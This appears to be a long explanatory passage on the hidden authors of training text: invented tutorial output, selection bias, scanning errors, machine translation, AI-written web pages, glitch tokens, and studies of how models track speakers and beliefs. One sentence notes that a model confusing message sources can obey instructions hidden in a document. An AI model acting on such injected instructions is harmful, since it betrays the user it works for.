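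Predicting a score to within 5% is also a weaker requirement than minimizing log loss. An ideal predictor would give the right probability to every possible score, including the unlikely ones. Ko and colleagues did not test this directly, but they found that the model's predictions were more accurate when it was more confident.

### When a writer makes up the output

These experiments used real output, but people who write tutorials sometimes shorten, tidy or invent output. A tutorial might show `12345 access.log` for a file that never existed. In these cases a person chose the text, so predicting it means predicting a writer.

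Suppose that 10% of the five-digit line counts in a corpus are invented, and that 2% of the invented ones are 12345. Suppose also that real counts are equally likely to be any five-digit number, and that nobody invents 48213. An ideal predictor then gives 12345 a probability of about 0.2%, which is 200 times the probability it gives 48213. After 12345 appears, the probability that the writer made it up is over 99%, and the predictor should raise the probability of other suspiciously neat numbers later in the text.

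Invented output can also be wrong. A writer might multiply 217 by 13 by hand and put 2811 under the command, where a working computer would have printed 2821. A perfect simulator of the computer gives 2811 a probability of zero, but a perfect predictor of tutorials gives it a small positive probability because writers sometimes make such mistakes. The claim that an error about the reply is an error about the world therefore holds only when the document records the reply faithfully.

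Mistakes like this can survive for years, since nothing breaks when a page is wrong. *CWM* similarly notes that software build instructions written for people can go out of date without anyone noticing, while instructions that a machine follows fail visibly. Meta's team also had a language model retell execution traces in plain English and discarded every retelling whose final output disagreed with the real run. Ordinary web pages get no such check, so they are less reliable evidence about computers than traces are.

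### When a writer picks the run that worked

Authors can skew a corpus of program outputs without altering any of them, by publishing some runs and leaving out others. Suppose a command succeeds 60% of the time, and people publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Successes then make up 93% of the published runs (0.54 out of 0.58), so an ideal predictor gives success a probability of 93%. That is right for published runs, but anyone who used it to decide whether to run the command would greatly overestimate the chance of success, which is still 60%.

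The blogger's page is the result of selection. Few people write about a night when the access log had only seven thousand lines, so the counts in posts like this one are larger than the counts on most servers.

*MiraBench* (2026) describes a related error in models that generate video of robots. In one test, the instructions stated that the robot tried to lift a milk carton and failed, but the model generated a successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training on mostly successful attempts, but that cannot be the whole explanation. An ideal predictor would have taken the word "failed" into account however rare failures were, whereas this model had not learned well enough what failure looks like.

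People who build training data from program runs have to decide whether to keep failed runs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues discarded inputs that caused runtime errors. Ko and colleagues kept failed runs, which made up 59% of their training programs, because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs. Meta's team also kept sessions in which the agent did not fix the bug. These sessions are poor demonstrations of how to fix software, but the computer's output in them is as correct as in any other session.

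## Text that no one composed: templates, scanning errors, edits and machine translation

The blog software ends the middle page of the blogger's post with the footer "Page 2 of 3". To predict the footer well, a model has to learn roughly how much text this software puts on a page. To predict the 3, it also has to estimate how much more the blogger wrote, because the software had the whole post when it added the footer, but the model has only the text up to that point.

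Menus, copyright lines and cookie notices are easier to predict, because a site repeats them on every page. After a word or two, a model that has learned the template can predict the rest with almost no loss. The web contains a lot of this text. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a program that cleans web pages for training and applied it to 18 million English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The program left 7.44 billion tokens, compared with 14.10 billion when the researchers switched off the step that strips menus, footers and advertisements. So the program classed about 47% of the text on the pages it kept as something other than main content. This text probably accounts for a much smaller share of the loss, since a model soon learns to predict repeated text.

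### Misread pages and a missing dot

Character recognition turns a picture of a page into text, and its errors depend on the shapes of letters. A program may read the "rn" in "modern" as an "m", which puts the word "modem" in the scanned text of a novel from 1890, whose author had never heard the word. A good predictor of scanned novels gives "modem" a small probability there, and a larger one if the same scan has already confused the two shapes.

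When a scanning program misses the gap between two columns, it reads straight across the page, so each line of the stored text begins in one passage and ends in another. To predict such a text, a model has to follow both passages at once and switch between them every half line.

An error of this kind may have produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that does not exist. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on waste water and pointed it out online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent research, found it in several more papers, most of which had authors from Iran. He suggested that it came from a 1959 article in which "vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right column.

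Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two scanned papers from the 1950s. They also describe a second error, involving the common technique of scanning electron microscopy. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

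Snoswell and colleagues attribute the phrase to a coincidence of the two errors. But the dot alone would explain the Iranian papers, and nobody has shown that anyone took the phrase from the scans. On either account, no one meant the phrase, because the writers in 1959 discussed the vegetative cell wall in one sentence and electron microscopy in another, and the later researchers presumably meant "scanning".

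Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them extracts from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times more likely than the next candidate. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

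If a paper's stored text contains the phrase, a model that supplies it has predicted the text correctly. But the phrase is the wrong answer for anyone who wants to know how the researchers examined their samples. The test therefore shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not how often they would use it elsewhere.

### Sentences with several editors

The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. Another publisher, MDPI, changed it to "scanning electron microscopy" in one article, according to Retraction Watch. A model trained on the corrected article predicts a word that the article's authors did not submit.

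A page that anyone can edit, such as an encyclopedia entry, often contains sentences that no single person composed. Suppose one person writes "The bridge opened in 1931 and is the finest in the country." A second corrects the year to 1932, a third replaces "the finest" with "one of the longest", and a fourth moves the date to the front. The page now reads "Opened in 1932, the bridge is one of the longest in the country." A model trained on the finished page has to predict the combined result of their edits, usually without seeing the earlier versions.

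Deletions alone can make such pages very different from their first drafts. Suppose 30% of first drafts contain a boast, and each of ten later readers has a 20% chance of deleting it. The boast survives all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it remains on only about 3% of finished pages. An ideal predictor of the finished pages therefore produces boasts about a tenth as often as the people who wrote the drafts, even though no reader was aiming for that rate and each left most boasts in place. The chess models needed a low temperature to favor the moves most players would make over individual players' blunders. Here the readers have already removed most of the boasts before training begins, so sampling at temperature 1 is enough.

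### Machine translation

When a program translates an English page into Swahili, the page's author may know nothing about the Swahili version. To predict that version, a model has to learn the patterns in the program's output as well as the language. It would predict best if it could reconstruct the English sentence, because the program's output depends on little else. When the English isn't on the page, it is one of the unseen causes of the text that the model would have to infer.

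Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from crawls made between December 2017 and February 2020. They included only sentences that had a translation elsewhere on the web, and 57.1% of these existed in three or more languages. That is a share of sentences with translations, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation, and those figures include originals as well as translations.

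The researchers had no labels showing which translations came from machines, so they inferred this from quality. Sentences that existed in eight or more languages averaged 68.3 on an automatic quality measure, against 74.5 for sentences in only two. In languages with little text online, most translated sentences existed in many languages, and a large fraction of all sentences had a translation. The crawls are old, so the figures don't directly measure the web of 2026.

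The text people choose to translate also differs from the text they write. English sentences with eight or more versions averaged 60 characters, compared with 104 for those with two. Opinion and conversation made up 40% of the first group and 22.5% of the second. When the researchers searched for a sample of the sentences with eight or more versions, most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, or tips for new boat owners. These were probably published for advertising revenue. A model of a small language may therefore learn a lot from translated articles on subjects that no speaker of the language chose to write about.

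Some developers now deliberately add translations to their training data. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a collection of 1.7 trillion tokens made by translating English educational pages into nine languages. The collection is more than half the size of the Dolma corpus.

### Pages written by language models

A shop owner who asks a chatbot for a product description chooses the subject and perhaps the length, but the model generates the wording. A model later trained on that page has to predict the earlier model's patterns. Few of the people who publish such pages can have wanted the changes that Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*: em dashes had become about twice as frequent on the web as in 2023, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled.

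Estimates of how much text this affects vary widely. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors made by AI-text detectors. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran one of the same detectors on English pages and reported what it flagged. The marketing firm Graphite used a different detector on 65,000 web addresses, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

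| Source | What it counts | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in the sample | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The English pages published since ChatGPT appeared | July 2026 | 35% |
| Axios, on Graphite's data | Newly published articles | November 2024 to 2025 | About half |

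Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. An archive of the web holds many pages from before 2022, so its share of AI text is lower than the share among new articles. The difference between the first two rows is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others, so including other languages can't explain their higher figure. More likely reasons are that they corrected for text that detectors miss, that they excluded very short pages, and that the studies differ on how much editing by a model counts as AI text.

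The share of AI text also varies by site. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them, and estimated a share of 11.6% for pages in the top group and 27.5% for those in the bottom group. A corpus will contain less AI text if its builder favours well-known sites, and even less if the builder also includes crawls from before 2022.

### What cleaning removes, leaves and adds

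Developers clean their text before training, which reduces how much of this material reaches the model. The rules behind three well-known corpora cut Yu and colleagues' collection from 17.69 billion tokens to between 5.06 and 7.04 billion. Cleaning also improves the model's performance. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 17% lower on a set of standard tests when its training text still contained the menus and footers.

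But these rules measure features such as length, repetition and the proportion of symbols, and they don't detect whether a person composed the text. In a sample of 5,000 pages, a language model used as a judge rated 31% to 65% of the pages each rule dropped as worth keeping. The judge was also software, so its disagreement with the rules is only indirect evidence about quality. A limit on symbols might well exclude the blogger's post because it contains commands and a table of error counts. A model trained on the remaining pages would learn that people seldom put tables in posts about server faults, because the filter had removed posts that contained them.

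The program that extracts the text also affects which pages pass the filter. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared three such programs, applying the same filter to the output of each. On 26.7% of web domains, at least 60% of the pages that passed came from only one of the three. Whether a page enters the corpus can therefore depend on how well its layout suits the extraction program.

Fluent machine translation and AI-written pages pass most filtering rules. So does spam inside an otherwise normal page, if the filter must keep or drop the whole page. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found a Chinese news page in the public corpus mC4 with gambling advertisements at the start and end. One lottery's name appeared 67 times. The journalist's report is intact in the middle, so a model has to learn where the advertisements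 stop and the report begins to predict the page well.

Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out every page that contains the known error "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

Cleaning can add text that no person wrote. Yu and colleagues' program rewrites pages that seem informative but badly written. Without those rewritten pages, its output shrinks from 7.44 to 6.62 billion tokens, so about 11% of the finished corpus consists of pages reworded by a language model.

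Finally, models are trained on sequences of limited length, 2,048 tokens in these experiments. If the developer splits a 5,000-token post to fit, the last piece starts at token 4,097, perhaps in the middle of a sentence about a retry loop that the model has not seen mentioned. The model has to learn that a text can begin or break off anywhere, even though its author gave it a beginning and an end.

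### Glitch tokens

Filtering can also come too late, because a tokenizer's vocabulary stays fixed once developers have built it from a sample of text. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave bizarrely. When asked to repeat one of these strings, a model might evade the request, produce an unrelated word or insult the user. With some tokens, the answers varied between attempts even at temperature zero, where they should be the same.

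SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a Reddit user who posted on r/counting, a forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. Several other names from the forum's chart of top counters had also become tokens, though davidjl123 was shortened to "davidjl". Further glitch tokens came from the code of an online shop and the logs of computer games such as Minecraft. Others were runs of the characters "ÃÂ", 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters long, which probably came from text that programs had repeatedly decoded in the wrong format. The lengths double because the tokenizer kept merging pairs of identical neighbours.

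The usual explanation is that these strings were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare or absent in the text used to train the network. A filter that removed comments consisting only of numbers would have had this effect. This explanation is an inference, because OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 mentions no separate text for building the vocabulary. Whatever the cause, a token that hardly ever appeared in training puts the network close to the zero-probability contexts where log loss does not constrain its behaviour.

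A token can also be rare in training without any filter. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", which one tokenizer creates as an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure". Whenever the full word appears, the tokenizer merges the piece into it, so the network is rarely trained on the piece by itself.

Spam produced a later set of glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues, who found the gambling advertisements in mC4, examined the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with several later OpenAI models. They classed 46.6% of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters as polluted, mostly with gambling or pornography. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary has no such tokens, repeated all the same phrases correctly. Given one polluted token, GPT-4o tended to write others, which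 is how a spam page would continue.

According to Tang and colleagues, glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. On ten open models, an average of 14.9% of the vocabulary failed at least one of three tests: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. This is a much looser standard for a glitch token than the one from 2023, since a model can count letters badly without behaving strangely. Some of the failures still matter in use. When asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, a model described a game about building forts. It answered correctly when the name had a space in the middle.

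Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same characters, without changing the model. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens. The user's text did not change, so these failures came from how the tokenizer had split it.

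## Quoted speech, dialogue and fictional characters as many agents in one document

Ruth's e-mail differs from the footer and the line count on the blogger's page because a person, Ruth, chose every word of it. She had her own view of the server and wanted help with it, so to predict the e-mail well, a model has to predict her rather than the blogger. At the closing quotation mark, it has to go back to predicting the blogger.

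Many documents contain the words of several people, real or invented, one inside another. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Arthur Conan Doyle is the author, Dr Watson is usually the narrator, and Holmes is a character whose speech Watson reports. When Holmes reads a client's letter aloud, the letter adds a fourth layer. Holmes often knows who committed the crime before Watson does, and Doyle could decide the answer before either of them appeared to know it. News reports also contain speech within speech, such as when a reporter quotes a minister who is repeating an adviser's remark. But the reporter, the minister and the adviser each chose their own words, while Doyle chose the words in every layer of his stories.

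In reported speech, the wording and the information can also come from different people. "Disk on the web server is full" is Ruth's sentence. If the blogger had written "Ruth said we'd run out of space", the information would still have come from Ruth, but the words would have been the blogger's.

### The same words in three documents

Consider this exchange:

> "By Friday the company will be mine," said Voss.
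>
> "Not while I'm running it," said Hale.

With small changes of layout, the same dialogue could come from the transcript of a recorded phone call, a thriller, or a joint interview that a magazine editor cut down a month later.

| | Phone call | Thriller | Edited interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the words | Voss and Hale | The novelist | Voss and Hale, then the editor |
| What could shape Voss's line | What Voss knew and wanted at that moment | Anything in the novelist's plan, including Hale's secrets and the ending | What Voss knew then, and what the editor knew a month later |
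| Who ended each turn | Whoever stopped or interrupted | The novelist | Often the editor |

Suppose that 30% of people who make this boast turn out to be right. In the phone call, Voss then has about a 30% chance of getting the company, unless the rest of the call suggests otherwise. If villains who announce their plans early in a thriller succeed only 5% of the time, his chance in the thriller is 5%. The magazine's editor, like the novelist, knows how the story ends. Suppose the editor prints 20% of the boasts that came true and 60% of those that failed, because a failed boast makes a better story. Voss then succeeds in only 12.5% of the printed interviews that contain the line (0.06 out of 0.48). A model predicting the next paragraph should therefore use a different probability in each case, even though nobody invented any of the interview.

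The phone call also has a property that the other two lack. Write $h$ for what the two have said so far, $k_V$ for everything Voss privately knows and wants, and $k_H$ for the same about Hale. Then

$$P(\text{Voss's next line} \mid h, k_V, k_H) = \pi_V(\text{line} \mid h, k_V)$$

where $\pi_V$ is Voss's policy. Hale's secrets drop out because Voss has no access to them. (Anything both of them know belongs in both $k_V$ and $k_H$.) In the thriller they do not drop out, since the novelist who writes Voss's line also knows what Hale is hiding.

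The probability of a character's reply can depend on whether the dialogue was transcribed or invented. Suppose two strangers at a party each have five friends, and exactly one friend is shared. If the first speaker names a friend at random, the other knows that friend with a probability of 20%. A writer who knows both lists and wants the characters to find the connection might have the first speaker name the shared friend 95% of the time. So after "Do you know Jacob?", a reader who doesn't know which friend is shared should give "yes" a probability of 20% in a transcript and 95% in an invented scene. If the document is equally likely to be either, the probability of "yes" is about 58%, and a "yes" raises the probability that the scene was invented from 50% to about 83%.

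### One writer for both sides

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, ran this comparison with language models as the writers. They used 90 social situations, such as two strangers looking for a mutual friend or two people haggling over an old chair, and gave each character a private goal. In one condition, a single model was given all the information and wrote the whole conversation. In the other, two copies of a model each played one character and were given only that character's information. They ran 450 conversations per condition with each of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B.

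When one model wrote both parts, a third model judged that the characters achieved their goals more often than when two separate models played them, and people found the conversations more natural. But the characters used knowledge they should not have had. On average, the mutual friend's name came up 13% of the way through the conversation when one model wrote both parts, and 39% of the way through when two models had to find it. Haggling ended in a sale 94% of the time with one model and 30% of the time with two.

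A third condition helps explain these gaps. Zhou and colleagues kept two separate models but told each one the other's goals and secrets. These informed models matched the single writer at finding mutual friends, so the gap on that task came from missing information. In haggling, they still did significantly worse than the single writer. A writer who controls both parties can have the seller agree, whereas a buyer who knows the seller's lowest price still has to persuade the seller.

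The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by a single writer and had it play one character at a time. Its haggling now ended in a sale 93% of the time, but it barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to bring up a name confidently, as the characters in the scripts do, without having the other person's list. The learner in the corridor had the same problem when it copied a teacher who could see the goal, except that here the hidden information is the writer's view of both characters.

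These writers were language models from 2023, and a good novelist hides coincidences better than they did. But a corpus contains a lot of invented dialogue, so a model that learns conversation from it learns partly from characters whose author knew both sides of the conversation.

### Working out who is speaking

The next speaker is a hidden fact that a model has to infer from the text, like the pilot in the pooled flight logs. Each flight had a single pilot, but the speaker in a dialogue changes every few lines, so a good predictor has to keep what it has inferred about each person until that person speaks again. It also has to predict when the speaker will change. A closing quotation mark after "Can you look?" depends on whether Ruth had finished her message and whether the blogger wanted to quote the rest. A chat model that handles these changes badly may go on to write the user's next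 message.

Names, quotation marks and paragraph breaks help a model identify who is speaking, but English novels often name the speaker only after the speech. In "'Put it down,' she said," the model has to predict the whole command before the text shows who gave it, with only context and style as clues to the speaker.

Real conversations contain some of these clues even without names. *Voices as Handles* (2026) removed the speaker labels from 120 transcripts but kept the breaks between turns, and prompted GPT-5.6-terra to count the speakers. The model gave the right number for about 34% of the transcripts and was within one for 72%. Counting speakers is easier in one way than attributing lines to them, because a model can detect that a meeting has many speakers without identifying who said what.

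Novels allow a more direct test, because readers can label each quotation with its speaker. *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels* (Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues, 2023) divides the task into finding the characters, working out which names and pronouns refer to the same character, finding the quotations, and matching each quotation to a speaker. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026), Michel, Attali and Epure trained a system to do the matching. They tested it on more than 35,000 quotations from 22 classic English novels, always on books it had not trained on, and compared it with Llama-3-8b, a general language model with 8 billion parameters.

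| How the text introduces the speaker | Trained system | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| By name ("Sarrasine cried") | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| By a pronoun or description ("she said") | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Not at all | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| All quotations | 94.5% | 89.8% |

The third row matters most because a reader has to identify those speakers from what they say and whose turn it is. The system did better overall when it assigned all the quotations in a passage together (94.5%) than when it assigned them one at a time (92.6%). Michel and colleagues attribute this improvement to a signal that links distant mentions of the same character. The signal was already present in the network they started from, which had been trained on ordinary text without speaker labels.

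A language model may do well at identifying speakers in classic novels because it has memorised the plots. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-3 on 28 novels and found that memorisation did not explain the model's large advantage over earlier systems.

Both kinds of system see the text before and after a quotation, and the researchers give them a list of the characters. A next-token predictor has neither the later text nor the list when it reaches the opening quotation mark. The scores therefore measure how well models can identify a speaker from finished text, which is easier than predicting that speaker's words.

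### A false-belief story

Knowing who speaks next helps little without knowing what that person believes. Psychologists test whether children can keep track of a character's beliefs by using stories in which the character misses an important event. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box.

| Event | Where the marble is | Where Sally believes it is | Where Anne thinks Sally believes it is |
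|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket while Anne watches | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally leaves | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Sally comes back | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Same ending, but Sally had secretly watched through the window | Box | Box | Basket |

A predictor needs all three right-hand columns. After "Sally goes to look in the", the likely next word is "basket". After "But the marble is in the", it is "box". If Sally asks where her marble is and Anne wants to keep it, Anne may well say "Where you left it", which is a lie in the first version and a mistake in the window version, because it will not fool Sally. A model that tracked only the marble might give "basket" a probability of 5% in the first sentence, a loss of 4.3 bits. A model that tracked Sally's belief and gave "basket" 95% would lose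 less than 0.1 bits.

The narrator's knowledge can differ from a character's within a single paragraph. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 the start of a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt made Pat someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then pointed out the mistake as the narrator. These are single samples, so they show that a model can distinguish the narrator's knowledge from a character's, but not how often it does.

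### Passing the test and failing a variation of it

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two influential sets of results. Michal Kosinski used forty false-belief tasks that a research assistant wrote from scratch, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to tasks of this kind that remove the false belief. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, passed the original story but failed the changed one.

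An ideal predictor would infer from the word "transparent" that the person can see what is in the bag. But in ordinary documents, a detailed description of a mislabelled bag nearly always leads to a mistaken belief, so a model can reduce its loss substantially by learning how such stories usually end. Ullman's changes test whether a model relies on that shortcut or tracks what the person can see.

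Conversations are harder than short stories because people come and go and learn things at different times. In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) asked models who knew what in such conversations. The best models of the time did significantly worse than people, even with step-by-step reasoning or extra training. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models now often pass short Sally–Anne tests but still do worse than people on harder ones.

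Some of those failures may have little to do with beliefs. A model that loses track of the marble will also get Sally's belief wrong. *Algorithmic Primitives* used a separate tool to read the story and track the state of the world, and the models' scores rose substantially. The paper suggests that a test this tool can solve was probably measuring reading and state tracking.

Using such knowledge in a conversation is a further skill. The benchmark *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) gives AI agents private facts and rules about who may learn them, in settings such as a workplace with group discussions and private messages. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1 for managing information. Unlike a novelist, who can revise an earlier page, an agent cannot take back a secret it has already sent in a message.

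### How a network looks up a belief

Correct answers alone do not show how a model reaches them. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, while it read very short stories. In one, Bob pours beer into an opaque bottle, and then Carla pours coffee into an opaque cup. The model then had to answer what one character believed was in one of the containers. If neither character could see the other, Bob had no belief about what the cup held, so the correct answer to that question was "unknown".

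A transformer processes every token through a stack of layers, and the researchers could follow the computation from layer to layer:

1. In layers 20–34, the network marks Bob as the first character and Carla as the second, and does the same for the containers.
2. In layers 33–38, it stores these markers with the drinks. The activity at "coffee" now contains the information "second character, second container, second drink".
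3. When the question asks what Carla believes about the cup, the network copies "second character" and "second container" to the last token before the answer. It matches them with the stored markers and retrieves "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and bring it forward.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. Their most convincing experiment tests the fourth step. They asked the same question about a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and copied the activity at the last token into the original run. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the word had already reached that token. When they copied it from layers 34–52, the answer became "beer". That answer is wrong in both stories and makes sense only if the copied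 activity represented "the first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the original.

A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds another lookback. The network marks the relation in layers 10–23, and by about layer 31 it has retrieved information about Carla to use in answering questions about Bob. Exactly what it retrieves is less certain, because several explanations fit when there are only two characters.

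The experiments used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly, so they explain its successes. Many other models failed, especially before post-training:

| Model | Neither character sees the other | The story states who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 96% | 91% |

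A low score here could reflect the prompt's format as much as a failure to track beliefs. The prompt began with six numbered instructions, including one to answer "unknown" where appropriate, and base models are not trained to follow instructions. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that predicting documents teaches a model to track beliefs.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used a format closer to ordinary text. They gave models a passage such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete sentences about it. After a few worked examples, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B completed sentences like "Anna thinks the cup is" correctly 98% of the time and the matching sentences about reality 100% of the time. Two smaller base models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B,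 scored at least 90% on both.

They also tested beliefs the text does not state. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the completion of "Carol thinks the cup is" in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B. Models with 3 billion parameters could not do this reliably. One of them scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter came last, suggesting that it was partly repeating the most recent colour.

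Steele and colleagues found that the base models represent the colour and the point of view separately. One part of the activity holds a colour, and replacing it changes answers about Anna's belief and about reality almost equally. Another part, at the end of the question, determines whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one. When the researchers replaced that part with activity from an unrelated text about somebody's belief, a model that would have given the cup's real colour always gave the believed one instead, and never the colour from the unrelated text. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, 2026) found that models use the same arrangement for fiction, hypothetical situations and other times. For example, a flower may be red in reality but purple in a portrait.

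The sentences in these experiments are short and nearly identical, unlike those in a novel, but the results show that pretraining alone can produce a network that keeps a character's belief separate from what the text presents as true.

### The current speaker and everyone else

A dialogue requires a model to hold information about at least two people at once. For *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters in turn, with four sentences hinting at a trait such as patience or ambition. They trained classifiers to recover the traits from the internal activity of the model Qwen3-32B. While the model was reading about one character, its activity also contained the previous character's trait, in a largely separate form. Bogdan and Lindsey call these two forms the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

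The same two slots appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. Neither speaker had a permanent slot. When either finished a turn, information from that turn moved to the prior-entity slot. This suits a predictor of documents, which has to deal with any pair of speakers. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that models continuing a real dialogue adapt their wording differently depending on which speaker they replace.

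Storing information does not guarantee that the model can use it. Qwen3-32B used the prior-entity slot to work out who came after Alice in a list, or whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. It did not use the slot to answer whether anyone in the story was tall, even though a classifier could read the answer there. Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that this would cause trouble when one word has to serve two people, and tried sentences like these:

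> Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks.

Most of the models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled to answer "drinks" when asked what Bob prepares. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled such sentences successfully, but the experiment did not identify how.

Chat models may also represent one speaker differently from the rest. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same message in a conversation three times, labelled as coming from the assistant, the user or the system (the operator's standing instructions). In 13 of 25 models, the internal activity set the assistant's version apart from the other two. Only seven models, all among those 13, could also identify which messages were their own. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 77% for messages with the assistant's label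 and at most 7% for the others. When the researchers replaced the activity's values along a few directions with those from the user's version, this recognition disappeared in all six models they edited.

"Own" here means only that the conversation labels the message as the assistant's; the model may not have written it. The label matters because a model that confuses sources can follow instructions hidden in a document as if the user had given them. The finding is compatible with Bogdan and Lindsey's, because they looked for the traits of people described in the text, while Li and colleagues looked for a trace of the label itself, in models trained to answer as the assistant.

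Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a difference between playing a character and writing about one. They split the activity of Gemma-3-4B, a small post-trained model, into simpler components and looked for those that make text sound like the assistant. These components were active when the model answered normally and, more weakly, when it played a dog or an English teacher. In the middle and later layers, they were absent when the model wrote a story with characters. The middle layer had only five of these components and the later layer had two, so the result needs confirmation in larger models.

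### Are characters only the author's words?

One might object that it is a mistake to speak of several agents, because only the author of a document acts. Voss is fictional and doesn't want anything. A novelist wrote the line "By Friday the company will be mine", so a model that predicts it is predicting the novelist.

For fiction, the objection is right about what caused the text. If an early reader complains that the detective could not have known about the knife, the novelist changes the line. Voss's knowledge and wishes affect the text only through the novelist's idea of them, and the novelist overrides them when the plot requires something else. A model that treated Voss as an independent person would overestimate his chances of success.

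The novelist chooses every word, but those choices depend partly on the characters, so predicting the novelist still requires keeping track of Voss. Novelists usually let characters say only what they could know, so a model that ignores this will often predict the wrong line. We would expect training on such authors to make the base models treat belief and reality separately, as they do.

The objection fails for verbatim quotation. The blogger decided to include Ruth's message but did not choose the words "something is still writing very fast". If Ruth had seen a different fault, her message would have been different, even with no change in the blogger's habits or aims. A transcript of a phone call may have no author, only two speakers and a typist.

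Quoted speech and fictional dialogue also differ in how much ability the text can contain. A biographer who cannot follow a proof can still print a mathematician's letter in full, and a model predicting that letter needs mathematics the biographer lacks. A novelist can call a character a brilliant mathematician, but any proof on the page has to come from the novelist or someone the novelist consulted. The novelist's only advantage is time, since a character's instant reply may have taken an afternoon to write.

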